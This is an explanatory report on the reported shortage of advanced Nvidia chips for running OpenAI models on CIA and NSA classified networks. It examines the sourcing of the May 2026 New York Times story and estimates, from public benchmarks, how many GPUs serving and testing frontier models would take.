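# The shortage of advanced chips for AI on CIA and NSA classified systems

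## What did officials say in May 2026?

On 22 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US agencies were having trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their secret computer networks, because those networks lacked enough of the advanced chips the software needed. The article, by Dustin Volz and Julian E. Barnes, drew on unnamed current and former US officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* is a syndicated copy. Most public discussion of the shortage goes back to the Times article, called the May report here, so it matters who made each of its claims.

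### The agencies, the models and the chips

The CIA gathers foreign intelligence, mainly from human sources, and analyses it for the president and other policymakers. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks from intruders. Both agencies want AI models because the models can search huge volumes of intelligence and find intercepted messages that analysts missed.

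A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on a series of these models, each replacing the last. A spy agency would install the model rather than the public website, so "the newest versions of ChatGPT" in the May report presumably means OpenAI's latest models.

Such models need computing power for both training and inference. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In inference, a person or program gives the finished model a question or document, and the model produces an answer. The agencies' difficulty was with inference, because OpenAI had already trained the models itself and an agency needed only enough hardware to run a copy.

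That can still require a lot of hardware. A model processes and generates text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and each token requires many calculations using the model's weights. More users and longer documents mean more tokens, and therefore more computation. Most large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Grace Blackwell, the hardware in short supply, is an Nvidia product that combines a general-purpose processor with Blackwell GPUs, which came out in 2025. It needs a data centre with a very large electricity supply and liquid cooling.

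A classified system is a computer network approved for secret or top-secret information and kept apart from the public internet. Agencies run much of their software on such systems in a classified cloud, meaning data centres that a commercial provider operates only for classified work. According to the May report, the main provider for their AI models is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. An analyst on one of these networks cannot log in to ChatGPT. Before analysts can use a model, somebody has to bring a copy inside, install it on chips that are already there, and obtain security approval for it. If those chips are too few or too old, spare capacity in a commercial data centre outside the network does not directly help.

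### The claims and their sources

Volz and Barnes made several separate claims, with differing authority behind them.

| Who | What they could not do | Cause given | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, NSA and other users of classified clouds | Test or use the newest ChatGPT versions without hindrance | Too few Grace Blackwell chips, which those versions require | Reporters' own voice |
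| Intelligence agencies | Keep pace in testing and deploying AI for top-secret work | The chip shortage | Officials, describing worry in the White House and Congress |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies | House enough of the current chips | Too little money set aside in past years | Reporters' own voice |
| Intelligence agencies | Get the new chips quickly, even with money in hand | Providers must first build suitable classified data centres | Reporters' own voice |
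| Agencies looking for a way round | Move work to unclassified networks without danger | Risk of exposing classified information | Former intelligence officials |
| The government | Cover future needs with the money now requested | Even larger sums likely to be necessary | Unnamed experts |

The central claim, in the first row, is that the shortfall had hampered the agencies. Volz and Barnes stated this without attribution. Their opening paragraph cites current and former officials, but for the news that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips. The same people probably described the shortfall. Newspapers often omit attribution for what their reporters regard as established, and a reporter may have good grounds that would expose a source if printed. But readers can't tell how many people vouched for the claim, whether any of them worked at the CIA or the NSA,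 or whether they had seen figures or only heard complaints.

In the May report, the reporters also explain the shortage in their own voice, writing that new models use more computing power than many technology experts expected even a year or two earlier. They then cite officials as saying that, as a result, people in the White House and Congress worried that the agencies were falling behind. This is decent evidence that senior people took the shortage seriously, but weaker evidence of how bad it was, since the officials were passing on a concern and gave no measurement.

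The original wording is also more careful than most retellings, because "hampered" leaves open whether the agencies could run the new models slowly, for only a few users, or not at all. Volz and Barnes write that even with immediate funding, the agencies would face a significant delay before AWS and other providers could build data centres with Grace Blackwells. This favours the most severe reading and suggests that the classified cloud has very few of these chips, perhaps none, though the reporters don't say so.

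In the article, "shortage" refers to two problems. One is the worldwide competition for AI chips, which also affected commercial companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had suffered outages and had at times limited use at peak hours. The other is a lack of classified buildings with the electricity and cooling that Grace Blackwell needs. The $9 billion request was aimed at least partly at the second problem, which may well have been the harder one for the agencies, since they could not use the chips without an approved place to run them.

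The central claim in the May report is best taken as one about particular models on particular networks. The shortage did not cut the NSA off from advanced AI altogether. According to the report, Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could run on the previous generation of chips, and the White House had authorised the agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The report also said that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not extend to the NSA, so new chips alone would not have let the agency use OpenAI's models.

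### What people said on the record

Only two people spoke under their own names about the agencies' needs or the reported shortfall. One was Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA who is now a senior fellow on AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He told Volz and Barnes that the intelligence agencies need "the best AI chips, models, systems, talent — on a timeline that matches the threat". In the words quoted, he gave an informed opinion about what the agencies should have, but did not confirm that they were short of chips or describe any case in which a shortage had stopped them.

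Steven Cheung, a White House spokesperson, declined to discuss the shortfall or what the administration was doing about it. He instead criticized "selectively sourced, unverified claims designed to drive headlines rather than truth". He also said the United States leads the world in technology and is well prepared for any issues that may arise.

Cheung called the claims unverified but did not deny any of them or point to an error. Cheung also objected to the leaking of national security deliberations, which suggests that the claims were not invented, but the wording of an angry press statement is weak evidence.

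The charge of selective sourcing deserves some weight. The officials were anonymous, and Congress had yet to approve the $9 billion, so anyone in government who wanted that money had a reason to describe the need in strong terms. However, Volz and Barnes also reported that the administration was already shifting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner, and officials seldom give up existing funds for a problem they do not believe in. That report comes from the same article, so it does not independently confirm the officials' claims.

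The CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, declined to comment. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic also declined, because the work was classified. Nvidia did not respond.

### One article or two?

*Not tanks or jets*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynetnews, credited the officials' information to The Information, a technology publication, as well as to The New York Times. This implied that a second newsroom had its own sources, which would make the account much stronger. However, the article gave no headline or date for a report in The Information, and its facts about the shortage (the sums of money, the Grace Blackwell chip, and the need for power and liquid cooling) all appear in the May report.

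*Dead Drop*, a column in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, credited only The New York Times, as did articles on two technology sites, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* and The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat*. The Information may have done its own reporting, but without an article to point to, it is safest to assume that all of this coverage rests on Volz and Barnes's reporting.

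The story also became more definite as other outlets repeated it. Volz and Barnes wrote that the shortfall hampered the agencies, but The Next Web said the agencies were "unable to fully install or test" the latest tools. It blamed the government's inability to secure enough physical chips and did not mention past underfunding. The Decoder presented Mythos as supposedly the only short-term fix for the NSA's classified networks, while the original called it a workaround and did not say there was no other. Ynetnews described Anthropic's contract with the government as signed, although officials had said the two sides were still finalising it. None of these differences points to new information. They look like ordinary distortions from retelling, and readers who see the stronger versions first will be more certain than the original justifies.

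On 26 May, four days after OpenAI declined to comment, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to the four party leaders in Congress asking them to act on a "strategic compute shortage". He meant that the government lacked a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff to run frontier models. He argued that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to install, and that the federal government had underinvested. He named one exception, Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security work because a suitable supercomputer, Venado, was already in place.

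OpenAI presumably knows where the government can and cannot run its models, so its letter, which is consistent with the May report, gives the report some support. But the letter is not independent confirmation, because Lehane cited the New York Times article as evidence of urgency, did not mention the CIA or the NSA, and was writing for a company that would gain customers from the spending he recommended.

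The best support from outside the article is an earlier remark by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Stanley submitted a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House armed services subcommittee on 14 May. Earlier that month, DefenseScoop reported, he spoke about new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and AWS, to put their AI on the department's classified networks. He listed computing capacity among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" to that work, along with the security approvals that software needs before it may run on or connect to a government network.

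He also gave a rare figure for demand, 894 million tokens a day in the military's "agentic workflows", where AI systems carry out tasks of several steps. That averages roughly 10,000 tokens a second. The figure doesn't show which models produced the tokens or on what chips, so it can't be used to calculate how much hardware is missing. Stanley was talking about the Pentagon, not about the CIA or the NSA in particular. But his remark shows that a named official had treated computing capacity as a problem for AI on classified networks before the May report appeared.

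### What nobody disclosed

The officials did not say how many chips the agencies have or need. The May report does not specify which versions of ChatGPT the agencies tried to test, how far any test got, or when the trouble began. It describes no operations delayed or intelligence missed because of the shortage. It also does not give the number of "other agencies that work on classified cloud networks."

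Congress has not published the missing details either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed in August, gives the $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program, the main US intelligence budget, only as a single total. The committee put the details of its budget recommendations in a classified annex, open to senators, the appropriations committees and the president. The bill's title on artificial intelligence has eleven sections, on matters such as labelling AI output and using AI to choose targets. None of them, as the committee summarised them, deals with chips or computing capacity.

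Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether the agencies were short by a few racks of equipment or by several large data centres. The closest alternative is to estimate the shortage from public engineering figures, starting with the minimum hardware one frontier model needs to answer questions.

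## How much computing power does it take to run a frontier model?

A few dozen GPUs can hold one copy of a frontier model. Serving that model to 20,000 people could take from under a hundred GPUs to tens of thousands, depending mainly on how they use it. OpenAI does not publish the size of the models behind ChatGPT, but a hypothetical model of plausible size gives a rough idea of the hardware needed.

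### From question to answer

Before a model can answer anything, the operator copies its weights, also called parameters, from storage into the GPUs' fast memory. Engineers describe a model's size by its number of parameters. The weights stay in memory as long as the model is in service, even when nobody is using it.

A user then sends a prompt, which is the question plus any accompanying documents. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPUs can process many of them at once. Engineers call this stage prefill, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate.

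The next stage is decoding, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPUs must fetch the relevant weights from memory again, and they often finish their calculations before the next weights arrive. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, explains in its *InferenceX Articles* that decoding speed therefore depends heavily on how fast data moves out of memory.

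As a result, each output token takes more GPU time than each input token. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 96 Nvidia H100 GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports their results as 52,300 input tokens a second and 22,300 output tokens a second for each eight-GPU server.

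The GPUs store some intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, so they don't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each conversation needs its own.

Many large models are also mixtures of experts. Much of such a model consists of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights a token uses are called its active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has roughly 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. This design greatly reduces the calculation per token but not the memory the model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts.

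### What one copy needs

Three formulas give the main quantities. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch, uses equivalent ones.

- Weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter
- Operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters
- Cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 in the second formula stands for one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. The 2 in the third stands for the two sets of numbers, keys and values, that the cache holds for each token. Layers are the successive stages of the network. Heads are parallel units within a layer that relate each token to earlier ones, and head size is how many numbers each head stores.

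A hypothetical model has 2 trillion parameters, each stored in 1 byte, and 100 billion of them are active. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and its cache stores each number in 2 bytes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 trillion × 1 byte | 2 terabytes (TB) |
| Operations per token | 2 × 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Cache per token | 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes | 0.33 megabytes |
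| Cache for 200,000 tokens | 200,000 × 0.33 megabytes | about 66 gigabytes (GB) |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. These GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the model would need four servers, or 32 GPUs. That leaves about 560 GB for caches, enough for eight conversations of 200,000 tokens (each about the length of a long book) or some 200 conversations of 8,000 tokens. The real capacity would be slightly lower because the software also needs some memory.

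Real models can need more or less memory and calculation than this one. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the 2 TB, but sometimes makes a model less accurate. DeepSeek's models compress the key-value cache to a small fraction of its usual size, but this requires more calculation. The rule of 2 operations per active parameter works best for short texts, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. If the invented model had 64 attention heads doing that work, it would need about 520 billion more operations per token at a length of 200,000 tokens, according to Erdil's formula. That is more than twice the 200 billion in the table.

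The smallest set of GPUs that can hold a model is usually not the best set to run it on. Nine H100s have enough memory for the 671 billion parameters of an older model, DeepSeek-V3, at 1 byte each. But Erdil found that the best balance of speed and cost came from 54 GPUs serving 247 requests at once.

### Why many users are cheaper than a few

Operators run many requests through the model together, which they call batching. The GPUs fetch a set of weights once and use it for every request in the batch. In a model without experts, the time to produce one token for each request is roughly the longer of these two:

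- Fetching time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory speed
- Calculating time = 2 × parameters × number of requests ÷ calculation speed

When GPUs process only a few requests at once, fetching the model's weights from memory takes longer than the calculations, so the calculating units sit idle for much of the time. Adding requests then adds almost no time until fetching and calculating take equally long, which happens at about 300 requests on an H100.

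Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches. One request to the invented model uses only 5% of the weights for each token, but different requests use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, the GPUs would have to fetch about 96% of the weights for a batch of only 64, and each expert would serve just three or four requests. Calculating would take as long as fetching only at about 6,000 requests, whose caches would take up a great deal of memory. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise finds that DeepSeek-V3 needs many more users than a conventional model to achieve the same economy of scale.

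A classified network with a few hundred approved users would probably get far fewer tokens from each GPU than a commercial service, which can combine requests from millions of customers. The classified network may seldom have more than a handful of requests waiting at once.

Batching doesn't reduce the memory needed for caches, because each conversation needs its own, except for any opening text it shares with others. Thirty conversations of 200,000 tokens each would take about 2 TB of cache on the invented model, as much memory as the weights.

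Larger batches also make each user wait longer for every token. In one setup that SemiAnalysis tested, each GPU produced about 5,900 tokens a second in total when each user received 25 a second, but only about 200 when each user received 260. An operator therefore has to decide how fast replies should be before estimating how many tokens each GPU will produce.

### Demand from a whole agency

Suppose an agency gives the model to 20,000 staff, and each uses 2 million tokens a day. Someone would use about that many by asking 20 questions a day about a 100,000-token file. The staff count and the daily usage are both assumptions, because the CIA and the NSA have published neither.

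Together the staff would use 40 billion tokens a day, or about 463,000 a second. If each GPU handles 1,000 tokens a second and use is spread evenly over the day, the agency needs about 463 GPUs. But most people work during the day. If all their use falls within eight hours, demand is three times the average, and the agency needs about 1,400 GPUs.

The assumed rate of 1,000 tokens a second affects the estimate as much as the number of staff does. Calculation speed alone would suggest a much higher rate. Processing 463,000 tokens a second requires about 9 × 10^16 operations a second, which 66 H100s could supply at 70% of their advertised speed, the fraction Erdil considers realistic. But GPUs spend much of their time fetching data and communicating with one another, and operators accept lower total output to keep replies fast.

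Measurements suggest that 1,000 tokens a second per GPU is reasonable for a busy service. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that SemiAnalysis measured 982, counting both input and output, for the model DeepSeek R1 on the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. Each user received 50 tokens a second.

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) also reproduces figures that DeepSeek released for its public service. Over 24 hours in February 2025, the service took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using about 1,800 GPUs on average, or nearly 5,000 tokens a second per GPU. However, it reused stored results for 342 billion of the input tokens, and excluding those lowers the rate to about 2,800. DeepSeek's models have 37 billion active parameters, so scaling to the invented model's 100 billion gives about 1,000 tokens a second per GPU.

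A threefold peak may be too high for some services. DeepSeek used only about 1.2 times as many GPUs at its busiest as on average. An agency with staff in many time zones, or with long jobs that can run overnight, could also spread its load more evenly.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps are output tokens, which are slower and more expensive to process than input tokens. A hypothetical model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer produces 21 times as much text as it would by answering directly, even though the user may see only the answer. The real ratio varies a lot with the model and the question.

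Agents increase the total in a different way, by working in many rounds, often using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In each round, the software sends the model the whole history so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each round adds 2,000 more. By the fiftieth round, the prompt is 108,000 tokens, but the model has processed a total of 2.95 million. Doubling the number of rounds would nearly quadruple that total.

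*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model tried four times to fix each of 500 real software problems. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one step. Most of the difference came from input tokens.

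They also found that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task, and that the runs that used the most tokens were not the most accurate. In those runs, the agents often wasted tokens by viewing and editing the same files repeatedly. GPT-5 needed over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an agency's choice of model can change its hardware needs considerably. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that clearer instructions also produced substantial savings on some coding tasks.

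The factor of 1,200 is for fixing software and probably doesn't apply to most intelligence work. According to Zee News, the consultancy McKinsey gave a much lower range in a report on US government agencies, finding that agent workflows routinely use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chatbot query.

If agents raised the invented agency's use from 2 million to 50 million tokens per person per day, it would need about 11,600 GPUs on average and 35,000 at peak. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every token takes the same amount of computation. In the fifty-round example, the model has already processed about 96% of the input, and a system that keeps the cache between rounds can skip most of the work of processing it again. SemiAnalysis built a test from real sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and calculated that a perfect system could reuse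 99.2% of the input in a typical case. If the agency could reuse 95% of all its tokens without any further computation, it would need only about 580 GPUs on average.

Reuse requires memory to hold the caches, though. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX: B200 vs B300*, SemiAnalysis ran 384 agent sessions at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GPUs with 50% more memory handled somewhat more work. The median prompt in its tests of that model was 88,000 tokens long. In the invented model, 384 such caches would take up about 11 TB, more than five times as much as the weights. An operator can move some of this to cheaper memory outside the GPUs, but must bring it back when the agent continues. Heavy agent use therefore requires between 580 and 11,600 GPUs, depending on how well the operator manages the caches.

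### How much do real organisations use?

The closest comparison is NATO. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the alliance had used up to 300 billion input and output tokens a month for cyber defence. Spread evenly over a month, that is 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. At 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, this would take 116 GPUs, a quarter of what the invented agency needs for its 2 million tokens per person.

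OpenAI called these "raw" tokens, which presumably means that the count includes reused input in full and so overstates the real load. OpenAI did not give the number of users, and "up to" indicates a peak rather than a typical month. Still, one kind of work at one organisation produced a load of this size. Dylan Browne, general manager of the NATO agency responsible, told Help Net Security (2026) that the agency would develop a deeper understanding of token consumption as it expanded its use.

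Cameron Stanley reported far fewer tokens for the Pentagon's agent workflows in May, 894 million a day. Ten or eleven GPUs could handle that load at the same assumed rate. But low use is weak evidence of low demand, because people can't use capacity they don't have.

Meta shows how high use can go when chips are plentiful and managers encourage it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's roughly 85,000 workers used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 23 million per person per day. The heaviest user alone accounted for 281 billion, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026), nearly as much as NATO in its busiest month. That article also reported that some employees ran agents for hours just to raise their totals, because an internal leaderboard ranked them by use, so Meta's total is weaker evidence of how much an organisation needs.

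Most companies use much less. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), which drew on conversations with more than 50 companies, attributed the extreme cases to bad incentives and lax oversight. One of the three largest US aerospace and defence manufacturers limited each employee to $250 a month. At $5 per million tokens, Fortune's price for one Claude model, this buys 50 million tokens, or a little over 2 million per working day. Some heavy users there spent their monthly allowance in four days, but at many of the companies most employees came nowhere near their limit. Two million tokens a day is therefore a high estimate of average use for a workforce that mainly asks questions, but a low one for staff who run agents all day.

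### How the estimate changes

The agency example assumes 20,000 staff, 2 million tokens per person per day, 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, and peak demand three times the average. Each row below changes one of these assumptions. The last two rows use SemiAnalysis' measurements in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. The B300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

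| Assumption | GPUs on average | GPUs at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 463 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 staff | 116 | 350 |
| 200,000 tokens per person per day | 46 | 140 |
| 23.5 million tokens, as at Meta | 5,400 | 16,300 |
| 50 million tokens, with no reuse of input | 11,600 | 35,000 |
| 74 tokens a second per GPU (H100) | 6,200 | 18,700 |
| 1,779 tokens a second per GPU (B300) | 260 | 780 |

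The amount each person uses the model changes the answer most, by a factor of 250 between the lowest and highest rows. It is also the hardest number to predict, because it depends on work people have not yet tried to do with the model.

The speed of each GPU depends on the setup and software as well as the type of chip. In the best setup that SemiAnalysis tested, the H100's speed rose from 74 tokens a second to 1,376, and the B300's rose from 1,779 to 15,868. With a software technique called speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Erdil calculated that this could double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, at about the same cost per token.

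### Testing takes far less

An agency that wants to know whether a model is accurate, secure and useful needs one working copy and enough computing power to run the tests. In a demanding evaluation by Bai and colleagues, each model made 2,000 attempts at software tasks. At an assumed 3 million tokens per attempt, that is 6 billion tokens per model. The 32 GPUs that can hold the invented model would process them in a little over two days at 1,000 tokens a second each, or in about three weeks at a tenth of that speed.

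Testing usually takes dozens of GPUs, while a service for a whole workforce takes hundreds or thousands. Some tests need more than the usual number. To find out whether a system can handle thousands of people at once, an agency has to run it near full size, at least briefly. Testing on networks that are cut off from each other also takes more GPUs, because each network needs its own copy of the system.

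The May report said that the agencies had trouble both testing and using the newest versions of ChatGPT. A shortage that limited only wider use could mean that the classified networks had hundreds of suitable GPUs and needed thousands. If a lack of chips also held up testing, the agencies probably could not spare even a few dozen GPUs that could run the model. They may have had very few GPUs of any kind, or plenty that were busy with other work or too old for OpenAI's software.

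## Why did the newest models call for newer chips, and what could older ones run?

Volz and Barnes wrote that the newest versions of ChatGPT "require Nvidia's superchip", meaning Grace Blackwell, but did not explain why. OpenAI designed its 2026 models for that hardware, and older chips run other models of similar size far more slowly. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI's models cannot run on older chips at all, and Volz and Barnes wrote in the same article that Anthropic's Mythos could run on them.

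An operator can split almost any model across more GPUs, so "require" could mean several things. The model might not fit in the memory of an agency's existing machines, or the links between those machines might be too slow. Its weights might use a number format that older chips cannot calculate with. OpenAI might have written its software for one kind of machine, or answers might cost too much on other machines. Or OpenAI might not offer the model on older hardware.

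### OpenAI's move to Grace Blackwell

Nvidia says that OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on systems that included both the GB200 NVL72 and the older Hopper generation. Hopper came just before Blackwell, and its main AI chips are the H100 and H200. The GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace processors, and it is the main form in which Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell.

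GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, ran entirely on GB200 racks, according to Nvidia. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) uses the same phrase for GPT-5.5 and adds the GB300 NVL72, a later rack with more memory. GPT-5.5 was released on 23 April, a month before the May report, so it was probably one of the versions the agencies wanted.

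"Co-designed" suggests that OpenAI's engineers chose features of the model, perhaps the number and size of its experts, to suit the rack. "Served on" describes where OpenAI runs the model for its own customers. Neither phrase rules out other hardware, but moving the model would probably mean redoing some of OpenAI's work. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, studied weeks of customer traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a GPU's computing cores. Those rules made the model generate tokens over 20% faster, but they may not suit a different chip.

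OpenAI has put a model on older chips for national security work before. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs o3, uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which pair the same Grace processor with a Hopper GPU. But o3 dates from 2025, when OpenAI still relied heavily on Hopper.

### An eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack

The table uses Nvidia's specifications to compare two eight-GPU Hopper servers with a Grace Blackwell rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the rack's speeds per GPU. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, describes the H200 server.

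| | H100 server | H200 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| GPU memory | 0.64 TB | 1.13 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Total memory speed | 27 TB/s | 38 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Link speed per GPU inside the unit, one way | 450 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Typical link speed per GPU to other units, one way | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations a second | 16 quadrillion | 16 quadrillion | 360 quadrillion |
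| 4-bit operations a second | not built in | not built in | 720 quadrillion |

The rack has nine times as many GPUs as the H100 server but about 21 times as much memory and memory bandwidth. Nvidia advertises 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, but that figure applies only to models in which many weights are zero in a regular pattern.

The invented 2 TB model needs at least four H100 servers or two H200 servers, and the servers have to communicate over the slower network. Eleven of the rack's 72 GPUs can hold it. If the whole rack runs one copy, 11.4 TB is left for caches, enough for about 170 conversations of 200,000 tokens each. The four H100 servers have room for eight such conversations.

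Older chips are still usable despite having less memory each. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains how engineers ran a trillion-parameter model on 128 H200s. Kimi K3, a larger model from the same Chinese company, Moonshot, is close in size to the invented model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most stored in 4 bits, and its files take up 1.56 TB, according to Hyperstack, a cloud company. SGLang's *Kimi K3* calls for 32 H100s, 16 H200s or 16 of the GPUs in a GB200 rack. By this measure, an agency needs the same number of H200s as Grace Blackwell GPUs to run one copy.

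### Why fast links matter

The links matter most for mixtures of experts, because each token uses experts that may be on different GPUs. At every layer with experts, a GPU sends its intermediate results to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then waits for their results. DeepSeek R1 chooses eight of 256 experts for each token in each of these layers. Each token requires about 120 exchanges, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*.

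A rough calculation for the invented model shows how long this can take. Suppose each token's intermediate result is 8,192 numbers, and in each layer the GPU sends it to eight experts at 1 byte per number and receives eight results at 2 bytes per number. Over 80 layers, that is about 16 MB per token, or about 315 MB for each round of tokens if the GPU is writing answers for 20 users at once. Moving that much data takes 0.35 milliseconds over the rack's internal links, but 6.3 milliseconds over the network between servers if all the chosen experts are on other servers. Giving each user 100 tokens a second requires a round every 10 milliseconds, so transfers over the network would use up most of the available time.

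Operators could avoid this traffic by keeping a full set of experts in each server, but then every server has to read all the weights. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) worked through this trade-off in *InferenceX v2* for DeepSeek R1, whose weights take up 670 GB at one byte per weight. Each GPU reads about 21 GB per round if 32 GPUs share one copy, but about 84 GB if every group of eight has its own.

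Another option is to divide the model by layers. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* gives a recipe for 32 H200s that splits the layers into four consecutive groups, one for each server. The experts then exchange data only within a server, and only the result of each group crosses the slower network. But each token must pass through the four servers in turn, which limits how quickly any one user gets an answer.

SemiAnalysis separated the effect of the links from that of newer chips by comparing the GB200 rack with B200 servers, which have similar Blackwell GPUs in groups of eight. When each user received 125 tokens a second, each GPU in the rack produced 4.4 times as many tokens as each GPU in the servers. At 25 tokens a second, the rack's advantage was only 15%, and at 250 the B200 servers were slightly ahead. At very high speeds, a system serves few users at once, so there is little data to move. At low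 speeds, the best setups spread the experts over only four GPUs.

The rack's advantage also depends on the model and the software. SemiAnalysis found that eight-GPU Blackwell servers beat the racks on MiniMax M3, a much smaller model, because the program that distributed requests across the rack became a bottleneck. For a different workload, reinforcement learning, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a 20% gain from keeping each group of experts inside one rack. Fast links alone therefore do not explain why a model would need Grace Blackwell rather than ordinary Blackwell servers, unless the operator also wants to serve many people quickly.

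### How much slower are the older chips?

SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek R1 on both generations of chips with 8-bit weights, about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The table combines SemiAnalysis's comparisons of the GB200 rack with the H100 and with the H200.

| Tokens a second for each user | Older chip | Tokens a second per older GPU | Tokens a second per GB200 GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
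| 54 | H100 | 554 | 6,310 | 11 |
| 77 | H100 | 224 | 5,707 | 26 |
| 100 | H100 | 149 | 4,728 | 32 |
| 65 | H200 | 1,065 | 6,057 | 5.7 |
| 99 | H200 | 746 | 4,759 | 6.4 |
| 133 | H200 | 588 | 2,941 | 5.0 |

The H200 runs DeepSeek R1 much better than the H100, although both calculate at the same speed. The H200's larger memory probably matters especially for this model, because one H200 server can hold the model's weights. One H100 server, with 640 GB, falls just short and has to share the work with other servers over the network. How well an agency can run a model this large therefore depends on which previous-generation chips it has, and the May report did not specify them.

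An agency would need about 820 H100s to match one rack at 54 tokens a second per user, and nearly 2,300 at 100 tokens a second. It would need only about 410 H200s to match the rack at 65 tokens a second.

In another test, Patel and colleagues found that the GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100 at 75 tokens a second per user, about twice the table's ratio at a similar speed. At 116 tokens a second the ratio reached 98, but the rack used 4-bit weights and the H100 used 8-bit ones. The H100 does worst at these speeds. Nvidia lent SemiAnalysis the latest racks for the benchmark, and Nvidia engineers helped check the settings for both generations.

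vLLM (2026), the project behind another widely used program for running models, reported smaller gains on DeepSeek models. It found that the newer B300 series was 8 times as fast as Hopper at processing prompts, and 10 to 20 times as fast when the GPUs both read prompts and wrote answers. In its announcement about GPT-5.5, Nvidia advertised 35 times lower cost per token for the GB200 rack than for the previous generation. SemiAnalysis' cost figures for DeepSeek R1 suggest 7 to 20 times against the H100 and about 3 to 4 times against the H200. They are approximate, because SemiAnalysis warns that it calculates costs differently for some setups.

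None of these tests used an OpenAI model, since outsiders cannot install one. The results support the idea that Grace Blackwell is needed to serve many people at a reasonable cost, but they don't rule out a small test on older chips.

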